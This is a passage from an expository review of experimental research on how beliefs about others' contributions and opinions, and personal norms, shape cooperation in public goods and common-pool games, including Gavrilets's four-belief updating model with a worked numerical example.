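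The results for proselfs also make it hard to dismiss the possibility that people project their own inclinations onto others. In a one-shot game, expectations should have little effect on the choices of people who care only about their own earnings. Yet the correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.58 among proselfs and 0.68 among prosocials, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pletzer and colleagues take this to mean that even proselfs are more willing to cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate. That may be true, since few people are completely selfish. But projection would produce a strong correlation in both groups even if expectations had no effect on cooperation.

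### Instrumental variables

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs something that changes a player's expectations but has no other influence on her contribution. Economists call this an instrumental variable.

Suppose each additional token a player expects from others makes her contribute 0.3 tokens more. Generous players expect 4 tokens more than other players, and would contribute 1.2 tokens more even if both groups had the same expectations. They therefore contribute 2.4 tokens more in total (0.3 × 4 + 1.2). A researcher who only compares the two groups would conclude that each expected token raises contributions by 0.6, twice the true effect.

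Now suppose a coin toss decides which players receive encouraging news, and the news raises their expectations by 2 tokens. Generous players are no more likely than others to get it, so generosity no longer distorts the comparison. Players who get the news contribute 0.6 tokens more than those who don't, and dividing 0.6 by 2 gives the correct effect of 0.3 tokens for each extra token expected.

*Estimating the causal effect of beliefs on contributions in repeated public good games* (Smith, 2012) used this approach and found that beliefs had about half the effect estimated by an ordinary regression. Expectations did influence contributions, but much of the correlation had other sources. A model in which players respond to their beliefs also performed well against models in which they match the others' previous contributions or correct their own deviation from the previous average.

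More than half of the correlation may be spurious. Players report their expectations imprecisely, and these random errors make an ordinary regression underestimate the effect of expectations. A good instrument also removes this bias, which by itself should raise the estimate. Since the estimate fell, projection and similar influences must have inflated the original estimate by more than the errors reduced it.

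The weakness of the method is that nobody can fully check whether the instrument affects contributions only through expectations. In a repeated game, that assumption is especially doubtful for the most obvious instruments, the others' earlier contributions. If a group member gave nothing in the last round, a player will expect less from him, but she may also be angry with him. She would then contribute less even if she were certain that he would give 20 tokens next time, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the effect of her anger to her expectations.

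Other researchers avoided this problem by using information about people who had played the game before. They found no evidence that ordinary estimates were distorted, in either one-shot or repeated decisions. We therefore shouldn't assume that "about half" applies to every public goods game. Smith (2015), in *Modeling the dynamics of contributions and beliefs in repeated public good games*, estimated at once how a player's beliefs affect her contribution and how her contribution affects her beliefs. He calls the second effect the projection bias.

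### News about other groups

A more direct approach is to change players' expectations before the game begins. Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen did this in *Can we manage first impressions in cooperation problems?* by showing players how other groups had behaved. An earlier paper, *Beware of Broken Windows! First Impressions in Public-Good Experiment*, reported that first impressions affected cooperation beyond the effect of players' initial benevolence.

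Players stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds and each received 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the pot paid every member 0.4 tokens. After seeing the contributions, players could pay to punish each other, and those who were punished could then pay to retaliate. Earlier players, who received no news, had contributed 16.45 tokens on average in Bonn and only 8.72 in London. Engel and colleagues therefore gave new players in Bonn discouraging news and new players in London encouraging news.

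The news was a single page at the end of the instructions. It showed how average contributions had changed over time in four earlier groups, which were either all cooperative or all uncooperative. Players knew that these groups had been deliberately selected and that everyone in their own group had received the same page.

Engel and colleagues asked 96 people in Jena, rather than the players themselves, to predict the average contribution in the first round, so being asked could not influence how the players played. These people read the same instructions as the players and earned €4 if their prediction was exactly right.

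| | Outsiders' prediction for round 1 | Actual average in round 1 | Actual average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, no news | 10.27 | 13.64 | 16.45 |
| Bonn, discouraging news | 8.04 | 9.78 | 10.71 |
| London, no news | 10.27 | 10.35 | 8.72 |
| London, encouraging news | 12.96 | 10.48 | 12.0 |

The discouraging news had a large effect in Bonn, where players contributed all their tokens in 60 per cent of cases without it but only 20 per cent with it. The encouraging news in London made almost no difference in the first round, but it seems to have prevented the usual decline in contributions. Over ten rounds, players contributed about 3.3 tokens more with the news than without it. With 28 groups, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157), although the difference in trends was.

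The first round is the cleanest test because in later rounds players also respond to what their own group does. If the news affected contributions only through empirical expectations, contributions should change roughly in proportion to players' predictions. But in Bonn, predictions fell by 2.2 tokens and contributions by 3.9, while in London predictions rose by 2.7 tokens and contributions by only 0.1.

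One possible reason is that people in Jena were a poor substitute for the Bonn players, who probably expected more than 10 tokens from each other to begin with. In that case, the bad news lowered their expectations by more than 2.2 tokens. Engel and colleagues also found that people who predicted high contributions were less confident in their predictions than those who predicted low ones, so a player who expects 13 tokens may not be sure enough to risk much in the first round.

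The page may also have changed beliefs other than empirical expectations. It showed how many players had given nothing and how much players had retaliated after being punished, so it could have affected how safe players thought it was to punish free riders. Players may also have inferred from other groups' behaviour what people consider acceptable. The effect of the news is good evidence that learning about others' behaviour changes cooperation, but not that predictions of others' contributions are the only beliefs involved.

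The comparison is also weakened because players were not randomly assigned to receive the news. Those without it came from two earlier studies. Engel and colleagues used the same laboratories as those studies and, in London, the same software, but the participants may still have differed.

*Managing expectations* (Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen, 2021), the published version of the study, reports that news has an effect when it is surprising. Bad news matters where people usually cooperate, and good news where they usually don't. This fits an expectations-based explanation, because news that only confirms what a player already believes should not change her expectations. The effect was the same whether the news was public or private, so players did not seem to need to know that everyone else had seen it. But bad news also made punishment less effective, which helps to explain why cooperation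 did not recover in the groups that received it and makes their later contributions harder to attribute to their initial expectations.

Withholding information can also affect cooperation. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) let players choose whether to see what others had contributed, and varied the default. Cooperation declined more slowly when the default was to see nothing, which the researchers attribute to players' beliefs about others' contributions. Players who don't see free riding can stay optimistic for longer.

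### Behaviour against norms

None of these experiments changed empirical and normative expectations separately. Bicchieri and Xiao tried to do this in the dictator game for which they developed their two-step method of measuring norms. They gave dictators information that pushed their expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. For some dictators, the information about what others did conflicted with the information about what others thought people should do.

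When dictators' empirical and normative expectations conflicted, their choices depended on what they thought other dictators had done. Their beliefs about what other dictators considered right had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for empirical expectations. This suggests that a person who hears that most people approve of sharing but few do it will tend not to share.

This was a one-shot giving game in which nobody's earnings depended on what other dictators did. It therefore does not directly test behavior in repeated social dilemmas, and there are arguments both for and against extending the result to them. Players in a public goods game have additional reasons to care about what others do, because they may want to avoid exploitation, return kindness or keep a partner cooperating. These reasons do not apply between dictators who never meet. If empirical expectations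 matter even without these reasons, they should matter at least as much with them.

But normative expectations may also matter more in a repeated game. A dictator who disappoints others suffers no consequences, but when a player stays in the same group for ten rounds, the others may respond to what she does. This matters most to people who follow norms only to avoid sanctions. In the hypothetical situations of the month-long experiment, players responded to others' opinions, on average more strongly than to others' contributions.

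A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that there is no effect. An effect of normative expectations is particularly hard to detect when people infer them partly from behaviour, because normative expectations then vary less independently of empirical expectations.

### Messages about what others judge fair

In *When Public Information Backfires*, Luckner, Álvarez-Benjumea and colleagues (2025) gave players normative information in a one-shot public goods game. In each group of four, two players had 10 tokens and two had 20, and each token contributed paid every player 0.3 tokens. Players read that participants in an earlier experiment had most often considered it fairest for everyone to contribute all their tokens. If all four did so, each would end up with 18 tokens, so the poorer players would gain 8 and the richer players would lose 2 compared with nobody contributing.

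The researchers sent players the message either privately or publicly. A public message should make players more certain that the others know about the norm. The researchers also had some groups solve a puzzle together beforehand to make the members feel more like a group. The table shows how many players followed the message.

| | Players with 10 tokens | Players with 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No puzzle, private message | 77% | 18% |
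| No puzzle, public message | 41% | 41% |
| Puzzle, private message | 83% | 67% |
| Puzzle, public message | 83% | 67% |

Making the message public did not help overall. Without the puzzle, 9 of 22 poorer players complied when the message was public, compared with 17 of 22 when it was not, while the increase among richer players was not statistically significant. With the puzzle, making the message public made no difference. The drop among poorer players comes from small groups, so it would be worth repeating the test before building a theory on it.

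These players' empirical expectations may help explain this. On average, poorer players without the puzzle put the chance that all the others had followed the message at 63 per cent when it was private and 48 per cent when it was public. That difference was not significant either, but it suggests that telling everyone about a norm does not necessarily convince people that everyone will follow it.

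Every player received the message in some form, so we cannot learn from the experiment whether hearing what others consider fair raises contributions. Comparing public and private messages only tests the effect of what players think the others have heard.

The puzzle, on the other hand, illustrates how a common cause can link expectations and cooperation. When the message was private, solving the puzzle raised compliance among richer players from 18 to 67 per cent. It also raised their estimate of the chance that all the others had contributed everything, from 37 to 66 per cent. They may have contributed because they expected more of their teammates. But they may also have cared more about the group after working together, so that they would have contributed more even without the higher expectations.

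### Personal norms as the common cause

Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2021), in *Personal and social norms in a multilevel public goods experiment*, measured personal normative beliefs alongside empirical and normative expectations, so they could check how much the expectations still predicted after accounting for personal norms. Their 634 British participants each divided 10 tokens between themselves, a local pot shared by four people and a global pot shared by eight. Each token in the local pot paid 0.6 tokens to every member of the local group. The global pot's return was 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6, depending on the condition.

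After making their only decision, participants stated how much a member of their local group ought to put in each pot, how much they thought the other members had put in, and how they thought the others had answered the first question. The table shows how many more tokens a participant contributed for each additional token in a given answer, holding the other answers constant.

| | Local pot | Global pot |
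|---|---|---|
| Personal normative belief | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Empirical expectation | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Normative expectation | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Personal norms were by far the best predictor of contributions. Empirical expectations still predicted contributions among people with the same personal norm, so personal norms cannot account for the whole correlation between empirical expectations and contributions. Normative expectations did not detectably improve the prediction, and a large positive effect is unlikely (for the local pot, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.16). In the 2020 repetition of the month-long experiment, normative expectations also predicted little once the researchers accounted for personal views.

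Participants also put less in one pot when they expected others to put more in the other. Projection alone would not obviously produce this pattern among people with the same personal norms and the same expectations for the first pot. It makes more sense if people chose where to put their tokens partly based on what they expected others to do.

However, participants answered all the questions after choosing, and they were not paid for reporting their personal normative beliefs, so they may have adjusted those answers to justify their choices. Personal norms would then look like a strong cause of contributions when they were partly a consequence, and the two expectations would explain less of the variation in contributions.

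To check whether players had lowered their personal norms to excuse themselves, Catola and colleagues put the same questions to about 100 people per condition who had not played. For the global pot, outsiders' personal norms were on average close to the players', except in one condition. For the local pot, outsiders set higher standards than players in two of the four conditions. That would fit players excusing themselves, but Catola and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders overestimated how much people favour their own local group.

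But comparing averages is a poor test of self-justification. If generous players raise their stated standard by two tokens and an equal number of free riders lower theirs by two, the average stays the same but the correlation between standards and contributions becomes much stronger. Asking players about their personal norms well before they know about the game would be a better test, as would comparing the spread of players' answers with the spread of outsiders'.

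Personal norms also changed with the payoffs. As the return from the global pot rose from 0.15 to 0.6, the amount players thought one should give to it rose from 3.1 to 4.6 tokens. Their empirical expectations rose from 3.0 to 3.9 tokens, and their contributions from 2.7 to 4.4. Payoffs can therefore make beliefs and contributions rise together, as a shared puzzle can, which is why Catola and colleagues held the return constant in their estimates.

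### Which causal claims hold?

The evidence that empirical expectations affect cooperation is fairly strong. Learning how others behaved changed contributions in a repeated public goods game, and Smith found an effect in the same direction using a different method. The size of the effect is much less certain. Half the ordinary estimate is a reasonable guess for games like Smith's, but the experiment with news about other groups suggests that pessimism may lower contributions more readily than optimism raises them. We also don't know how much of the effect comes from players' predictions and how much from what they infer about norms.

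None of these studies raised players' normative expectations, meaning their beliefs about what others consider right, in a repeated dilemma while holding constant their predictions of what others would do. The evidence that normative expectations matter comes mostly from hypothetical situations, while the evidence that they don't comes from one-shot games and from regressions that control for personal norms. As with the month-long experiments, those regressions could miss a real influence if players adopt the opinions they think others hold.

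## How do expectations and cooperation change each other from round to round?

In most repeated public goods games, players start by contributing a good part of their tokens and then contribute less as the rounds go on. Expectations may help explain this decline, because players base them partly on what others have contributed. If low contributions lower players' expectations and lower expectations make them contribute less, a small drop in either can grow into a large drop in both.

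### Giving a little less than one expects

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied this process with 140 students in Zurich. The students filled in a contribution table and played ten rounds of the same four-player game, in new groups each round. In every round, they predicted the others' average contribution and earned a little extra if they were close. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds.

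Contributions fell in all six sessions, from about 8 tokens out of 20 at the start to about 2 at the end. Predictions also fell, but they were nearly always higher than contributions.

New prediction = 0.12 + 0.57 × her last prediction + 0.42 × what the others last contributed

A player who expected the others to contribute 10 tokens and saw them contribute 5 would expect about 7.9 in the next round. If she expected 8 and saw 8, she would still expect 8. Players therefore became more pessimistic when the others contributed less than they expected, but hardly at all otherwise.

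Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions fell because most people give somewhat less than they expect others to give. Suppose all players expect 10 tokens at first, always give 80 per cent of what they expect, and then expect whatever they saw others give in the previous round. They give 8 tokens in the first round, so they expect 8 in the second and give 6.4. By the tenth round they give about 1 token, although none of them is selfish. If they gave as much as they expected from others, they would keep giving 10.

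The fall is slower if players only partly revise their expectations. The table compares players who expect exactly what they last saw with players who move their expectations 40 per cent of the way towards it, which is close to what the students did.

| Round | Full revision: expectation | Full revision: contribution | Partial revision: expectation | Partial revision: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
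| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Fischbacher and Gächter ran similar simulations using the students' own first-round choices and contribution tables. When the simulated players contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed close to 8 tokens. The way the students revised their predictions could by itself have lowered contributions by at most 14 per cent over the remaining nine rounds. When the simulated players followed the students' tables instead, contributions fell much faster than in the real game if players expected others to contribute what they had last seen, and about as fast as in the real game if players revised their expectations gradually.

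The decline also didn't depend on having free riders in the group. When every simulated player used the students' average response, which was to give about 1 token plus 0.425 tokens for each token expected, contributions fell almost as quickly as before. But they levelled off towards the end, while the students' contributions kept falling. In a population that followed this average response exactly, contributions would settle at about 1.7 tokens.

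Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the updating rule from the same ten rounds that they then simulated, so the close match between simulation and data is weaker evidence than it looks. The contribution tables are more independent evidence, but they predicted choices only moderately well. Students mostly gave more than their tables implied, perhaps because they hoped to encourage others. Smith's estimates also suggest that players partly project, inferring what others will do from their own intentions. If so, a loss of optimism lowers contributions by less than the simulation assumes.

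### Do players also change how they respond?

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation requires that players respond to a given contribution in the same way throughout the game. There is some evidence that they do, because students who filled in the table after playing ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who filled it in before playing. Of about 70 students in each group, 18 of those who played first and 14 of those who filled in the table first entered 0 in every row. More people may have become free riders with experience, but a difference of four could easily be chance.

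Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested this more directly by asking 134 people in Trento in every round how they would respond to a partner's transfer. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to a partner, and the experimenter tripled the transfer. One partner chose first and the other responded. Before learning their role, players stated how much they would transfer as first mover and how much they would transfer in response to each possible amount. They did this for ten rounds, each with a new random partner.

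In the first round, 67 per cent of players chose a conditionally cooperative strategy and 22 per cent always transferred nothing. Of the players who initially matched every transfer exactly, only 30 per cent still used this strategy most often in the last five rounds. For those who started by transferring nothing, the figure was 77 per cent. Players often switched from matching to giving nothing, but hardly ever the other way.

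A responder already knows what her partner has transferred, so she doesn't need to predict it. If she stops returning a transfer of 100 tokens, lower expectations of that partner cannot be the reason. She may still care what people in general do. The odds that a player used a conditional strategy rose by about half for every ten tokens she expected others to return for a full transfer. Players may have treated reciprocity as a norm worth following only if others follow it, or they may have assumed that others were like them.

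Changing beliefs accounted for only part of the decline. The odds of choosing a conditional strategy fell by about 21 per cent per round when Andreozzi and colleagues left beliefs out of the analysis, and by about 16 per cent when they held beliefs constant. The true contribution of beliefs may be somewhat larger, because players report their beliefs imprecisely and the estimated effect of the round number could therefore include part of the effect of beliefs.

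Andreozzi and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the decline. Cooperative players may have stopped reciprocating because they realised that others would not. Selfish players may have needed a few rounds to notice that returning a transfer earned them nothing. Players may also have cooperated early because they could meet the same people again, and stopped as the end approached.

In half of the sessions, first movers could see their partner's whole strategy after each round. If players were reacting to others' unwillingness to reciprocate, this should have sped up the decline, but it made no detectable difference. Andreozzi and colleagues therefore think that learning about the game mattered more. Their estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, because strategies could have changed 50% faster in these sessions without the difference being statistically significant.

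*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* also contrasts disappointment among cooperative people with learning, and favours learning. But people do not necessarily become more rational with experience. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. The borrowers took out group loans, and all members lost access to future credit if the group did not repay in full. Sabin and colleagues attribute much of the long-term decline in cooperation to departures from rational behaviour that varied over time.

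The Zurich and Trento results conflict less than they first appear to. Fischbacher and Gächter found that in the second half of the game, contributions followed students' tables more closely and their expectations less closely. By their estimates, a student who expected 8 tokens and had entered 4 in that row of the table gave about 6.0 tokens in the first five rounds and 5.3 in the last five. Students thus gave slightly less even when their expectations stayed the same, but this is a small part of the total fall of almost 6 tokens.

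In Trento, players had to reconsider their whole strategy ten times, each time right after seeing their earnings, which probably made them think harder about the incentives. They could also transfer only 0, 50 or 100 tokens, so a player who no longer wanted to return all 100 had to drop to 50 or 0, while a Zurich student who became a little less generous could give 7 tokens instead of 8. Disappointed expectations probably explain most of the decline in the ordinary game, while changes in how people respond matter more when players repeatedly review their strategies.

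### How experience changes normative expectations

Normative expectations may fall along with contributions, as players come to think that others no longer object to free riding. They could also stay high and slow the decline in contributions.

In Engel and Kurschilgen's 2013 experiment, behaviour and normative expectations developed together. The researchers relate this to customary law, which arises when people follow a practice and also come to regard it as binding. They also varied whether they presented the game in legal terms. The legal framing made no additional difference when players could not be sanctioned, but it was crucial to how well sanctions worked. One possible reason is that a sanction alone only makes keeping one's tokens less profitable, while people infer from a legal rule that others consider it wrong.

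Because behaviour and normative expectations developed together, we can't tell which changed the other, and the questions themselves may have raised contributions. If Engel and Kurschilgen used "normative expectations" to mean players' own views, as they did in their later work, the results are about personal normative beliefs.

*How does experienced behavior change normative expectations regarding socially beneficial actions?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants rated the appropriateness of contributions three times with the Krupka-Weber method: before a repeated public goods game, after it, and after a second repeated game. In the second game, groups could threaten to exclude members from shared non-monetary activities.

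Participants differed in which norm they saw at the start and in how experience changed their ratings. Expectations that one ought to contribute tended to emerge when the threat of exclusion raised contributions and kept them high, especially among people who had initially thought the norm was loose. People who already have a firm view of what others approve of presumably learn less from how a group behaves.

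These ratings could also have changed for reasons other than high contributions. Participants may infer from a threat of exclusion that others disapprove of free riding, even if they never see anyone contribute more. They also had more experience by the second game. A group that played two ordinary games in a row would show how much of the change came from experience alone.

### A model with four moving parts

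The studies so far followed one or two kinds of belief. In *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets (2021) proposed a model in which a player's action, personal norm (also called a personal normative belief), normative expectation and empirical expectation all change together. In a later review, Gavrilets and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other model that included all four.

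In the model, a player wants to earn money, but she also feels uncomfortable if her action differs from what she thinks is right, what she thinks others consider right, what she expects others to do, or what an authority recommends. Her utility is

payoff − ½*A*₁(action − personal norm)² − ½*A*₂(action − normative expectation)² − ½*A*₃(action − empirical expectation)² − ½*A*₄(action − official message)².

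Each *A* measures how much she minds that kind of mismatch. Because the mismatches enter as squares, being twice as far from a standard causes four times as much discomfort. If her payoff also falls with the square of the distance from the action that earns her the most, her best choice is a weighted average:

action = *B*₀ × payoff-maximising action + *B*₁ × personal norm + *B*₂ × normative expectation + *B*₃ × empirical expectation + *B*₄ × official message.

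The weights add up to 1. A player with a *B*₁ of 1 always does what she thinks is right, and one with a *B*₀ of 1 always maximises her earnings.

After each round, she sees the others' average action and revises her beliefs as follows.

New personal norm = old personal norm + α₁(own action − old personal norm) + β₁(others' action − old personal norm) + γ₁(message − old personal norm)

New normative expectation = old normative expectation + α₂(old personal norm − old normative expectation) + β₂(others' action − old normative expectation) + γ₂(message − old normative expectation)

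New empirical expectation = old empirical expectation + α₃(old normative expectation − old empirical expectation) + β₃(others' action − old empirical expectation) + γ₃(message − old empirical expectation)

The α terms represent psychological pressures towards consistency. People adjust their idea of what is right to fit what they have just done, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. They also assume that others share their standards and will act on them. The β terms represent learning from what others do, and the γ terms represent the influence of the authority.

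Fischbacher and Gächter's rule for predictions is almost the same as the last equation with α₃ = γ₃ = 0 and β₃ ≈ 0.4. But their players change only their predictions, while Gavrilets's players can also come to think that less cooperation is acceptable.

### Two rounds with numbers

Tverskoi, Guido and colleagues, in *Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs*, tested the model in Spain with a common-pool game. Each day for 35 days, players were placed in new groups of six and chose how many of their 30 points to spend on extracting a shared resource. The more the whole group extracted, the less each point yielded. The group earned the most if everyone spent 14 points, but if everyone spent 24, no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. Spending more points therefore means cooperating less.

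These figures imply that a player who expects the others to spend *e* points each earns the most by spending 84 − 2.5*e*, up to the maximum of 30. If she expects 24, her best choice is also 24. If she expects 18, the formula gives 39, so she should spend all 30.

Suppose a player thinks it right to spend 14 points, thinks the others consider 16 right, and expects them to spend 18. There is no official message. Her weights are 0.2 for the payoff-maximising action, 0.4 for her personal norm, 0.1 for her normative expectation and 0.3 for her empirical expectation. She spends

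0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 14 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.3 × 18 = 18.6 points.

She then sees that the others spent 20 points on average. If α₁ and β₁ are both 0.1, α₂ is 0.2, β₂ is 0.3, α₃ is 0.1 and β₃ is 0.5, her new beliefs are

- personal norm: 14 + 0.1 × (18.6 − 14) + 0.1 × (20 − 14) = 15.1
- normative expectation: 16 + 0.2 × (14 − 16) + 0.3 × (20 − 16) = 16.8
- empirical expectation: 18 + 0.1 × (16 − 18) + 0.5 × (20 − 18) = 18.8.

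In the second round she spends 19.3 points. If the others spend 21, the same equations give her beliefs at the start of the third round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal norm | 14 | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| Normative expectation | 16 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| Empirical expectation | 18 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Payoff-maximising action | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Own action | 18.6 | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| Others' average action | 20 | 21 | – |

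She becomes less cooperative, although her weights never change, because she expects the others to extract more and thinks more extraction is acceptable, partly because of her own past behavior. A daily message recommending 14 points would counteract this. If γ₁ were 0.3, for instance, the message would lower her personal norm by 0.3 points after the second round.

### Estimates from Spain and China

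Gavrilets and colleagues repeated the common-pool experiment in China and applied the model to the two month-long collective-risk experiments from Spain. They fitted the equations to each person's daily answers separately and then averaged the results. The data came from 283 people in the Spanish common-pool game, 226 in the Chinese one and 541 in the collective-risk games. In about half of the common-pool data, players saw a daily message saying that the group would earn the most if everyone spent 14 points.

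The table shows where each variable was heading in the common-pool game, according to curves that Gavrilets and colleagues fitted to the daily averages.

| | Action | Personal norm | Normative expectation | Empirical expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, no message | 21.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Spain, message | 21.7 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| China, no message | 23.9 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
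| China, message | 22.8 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.5 |

Players came to predict each other's behaviour quite accurately, but they still thought people should extract less than they did. In the Spanish condition without messages, personal norms moved halfway to their final level in about two days, while empirical expectations took about six and a half. Normative expectations settled between personal norms and behaviour in every condition, so players thought others' standards were somewhat laxer than their own.

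In the common-pool game, personal norms and empirical expectations had the largest weights in players' decisions in both countries, and normative expectations and payoffs had the smallest. Tverskoi and colleagues estimated that payoffs had about 20 per cent of the weight in Spain. In the collective-risk games, personal norms again had the largest weight. Payoffs had the smallest, except in one condition where they mattered about as much as empirical and normative expectations. Normative expectations had significantly more weight in the collective-risk games than in the common-pool game.

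Chinese players extracted more than Spanish players, even though payoffs had less weight in their decisions. This difference in weight was significant when there was no message. Gavrilets and colleagues attribute the higher extraction to conformity and to how Chinese players formed their expectations, which depended more on what they saw others do. This is plausible, although without messages the weights of the two expectations did not differ significantly between the countries. The participants were students from two countries that differ in many ways besides culture, so the cause need not be cultural.

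The daily message lowered extraction in China but not, on average, in Spain, where it seems to have lowered extraction for some people and raised it for others. Before the game, participants had sorted balls into two buckets, knowing that the rule was to use the one that paid less. Spanish participants who mostly broke this rule extracted more when they saw the message than similar people who saw none. The message also made personal norms matter less in both countries and made players conform somewhat more to what they expected of others.

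### Why do personal norms outweigh expectations?

People may care more about their own view of what is right. This is most plausible in the collective-risk game, where giving 50 points is an obvious fair share. A player who is sure about the right amount has less need for guidance from others. Gavrilets and colleagues add that players could lose everything if the group fell short, which makes the fair share stand out even more.

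Individual players also differed widely from the average. In the collective-risk games, about a third of players (190 of 541) acted mostly on their personal norms, while for nearly all the others no single factor dominated. Personal norms therefore have a high average weight partly because a minority followed them very closely. Some players, whom Gavrilets and colleagues call "stubborn", hardly ever revised these norms. There were about 80 of them in each of the two collective-risk experiments, and most thought that giving around 50 points was right.

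The way researchers asked the questions may also exaggerate the influence of personal norms. Players earned money for accurate answers about the two expectations, but researchers could not check the personal norms players reported. In the common-pool game, players answered just before choosing. Someone who had decided to spend 22 points could say that 22 was right, and the model would treat her plan as a norm that caused her choice. The equations allow past actions, but not planned actions, to influence personal norms.

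Normative expectations are also hard to separate from personal norms, because players assume that others share their views. The researchers had at most 35 daily observations for each person, and the two beliefs often moved together. Their statistical methods can handle such overlap, but when the two beliefs are nearly identical, the researchers cannot reliably determine which one influenced a choice.

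Even if the weights are accurate, they describe only direct influences. In the common-pool game example, the player's extraction rose by 1.5 points between the first and third rounds. Her changed personal norm accounts for 0.8 points of this, her empirical expectation for 0.5 and her normative expectation for 0.2. But her personal norm changed because she saw others extract more and because she had extracted more herself. Other players' behavior can therefore matter a great deal even when people mostly act on their own view of what is right.

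### What a weighted average leaves out

The linear form makes the model easy to estimate, but it requires each belief to have the same effect regardless of the player's other beliefs. If a player's normative expectation rises by 10 points and its weight is 0.2, she gives 2 points more, whether or not she expects anyone else to comply. But in Bicchieri's account, a normative expectation matters only if the player also expects enough compliance. Responses to the hypothetical situations in the collective-risk experiments fit neither view exactly, because other players' opinions mattered more when most people gave little.

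Using a weighted average also assumes that compromise is sensible. It usually is in the common-pool game, because earnings change gradually, but it can be the worst choice in the collective-risk game. At the low risk, a selfish player who expects 49 points from each of the others should give 55 to reach the target, but one who expects 47 should give nothing. A player torn between 55 and 0 might give 27. She would then lose 27 points, and the group would still miss the target.

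The model's learning coefficients are also constant, so good and bad news of the same size change beliefs by the same amount. The experiment with news about other groups suggests that people may respond more readily to bad news, at least at first. The three-stage study of normative expectations is also hard to reconcile with the model. In that study, behaviour seemed to change people's views of what others approve of mainly when it carried a normative signal, whereas in the model any observed behaviour changes those views at the same rate.

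Gavrilets and colleagues checked how well the equations reproduce the common-pool experiments by starting from players' first-day answers and simulating the remaining 34 days. The simulated averages were fairly close to the real ones. The largest errors came from 19 players in Spain and 9 in China who followed the official message at first, then abruptly extracted much more after seeing that others ignored it. The equations use a weighted average, which cannot easily describe such a sudden change.

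Abrupt changes may be common in ordinary public goods games as well. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and modelled players as switching between an intention to cooperate and an intention to defect. They classified 21.4 per cent of players as "Switchers", who often changed direction. Because Switchers' defections tended to be brief, Hausladen and colleagues suggest that groups could sometimes keep cooperation from breaking down by waiting before they respond. A player who lowers her expectations after every bad round may stop cooperating just before a Switcher resumes.

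## Do expectations work the same way with different partners?

Empirical and normative expectations are both beliefs about what theorists call a reference group, the particular people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone's choice. In an experiment, a participant's reference group could be the few people she is playing with, everyone in the room, or students in general. When a new member joins her group, her expectations should change if they are about that group, but hardly at all if they are about students in general.

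Researchers have studied how expectations depend on the partner by having people play with others who hold different views of what is right, or with computer programs.

### Groups that disagree about what is right

In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) allowed for disagreement by making the pot more valuable to some players than to others. Their 192 participants, almost all students in Utrecht, played in 64 groups of three and had 20 tokens per round. Each token in the pot paid 0.75 tokens to one member and 0.5 tokens to each of the other two. After seeing the contributions, players could pay to punish each other.

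At least two rules are reasonable for such a group. Everyone could contribute the same amount, or the member with the high return could contribute twice as much as the others so that everyone earns the same. The table shows what players earn under three arrangements. About a fifth of participants considered each one right.

| | Low-return members give | High-return member gives | Low-return members earn | High-return member earns |
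|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, full contributions | 20 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Compromise | 10 | 15 | 27.5 | 31.25 |
| Equal earnings | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Before learning their own return, participants stated how much each member of such a group ought to give. They then guessed what their group members had answered and could earn money for a correct guess. About 60 per cent expected the others to share their exact view.

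Otten and colleagues asked participants how much more the high-return member of a group should give than the others, then used their answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed. Participants were not told how the groups had been formed. The highest and lowest answers were 7.7 tokens apart on average in the groups that disagreed, compared with 1.2 in the groups that agreed.

Disagreement did not reduce cooperation. Over ten rounds, players gave an average of 14.2 tokens in groups that disagreed and 13.6 in groups that agreed. The data make a drop of more than about 1.4 tokens unlikely. The average view in a group mattered much more. Groups whose members thought people should give more gave more, with a correlation above 0.8 in the early rounds and 0.66 on average.

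Disagreement did so little harm partly because players tolerated contributions that fitted someone else's rule. They hardly punished low-return members who gave at least 10 tokens, although many thought these members should give more. Players may therefore believe in a stricter rule than they are willing to enforce.

### Newcomers

In *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2021) moved one low-return member of each group to another group after ten rounds, and everyone then played ten more. In half of the groups the newcomer disagreed with the two established members, and in the other half all three agreed. Players knew only that the newcomer came from a group with a different colour.

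Groups with a dissenting newcomer contributed 69 per cent of their tokens, compared with 75 per cent in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and about half of it existed before the switch. But the data do not rule out some harm from dissent, especially since groups that had contributed little in the first ten rounds improved only if the newcomer agreed with the established members.

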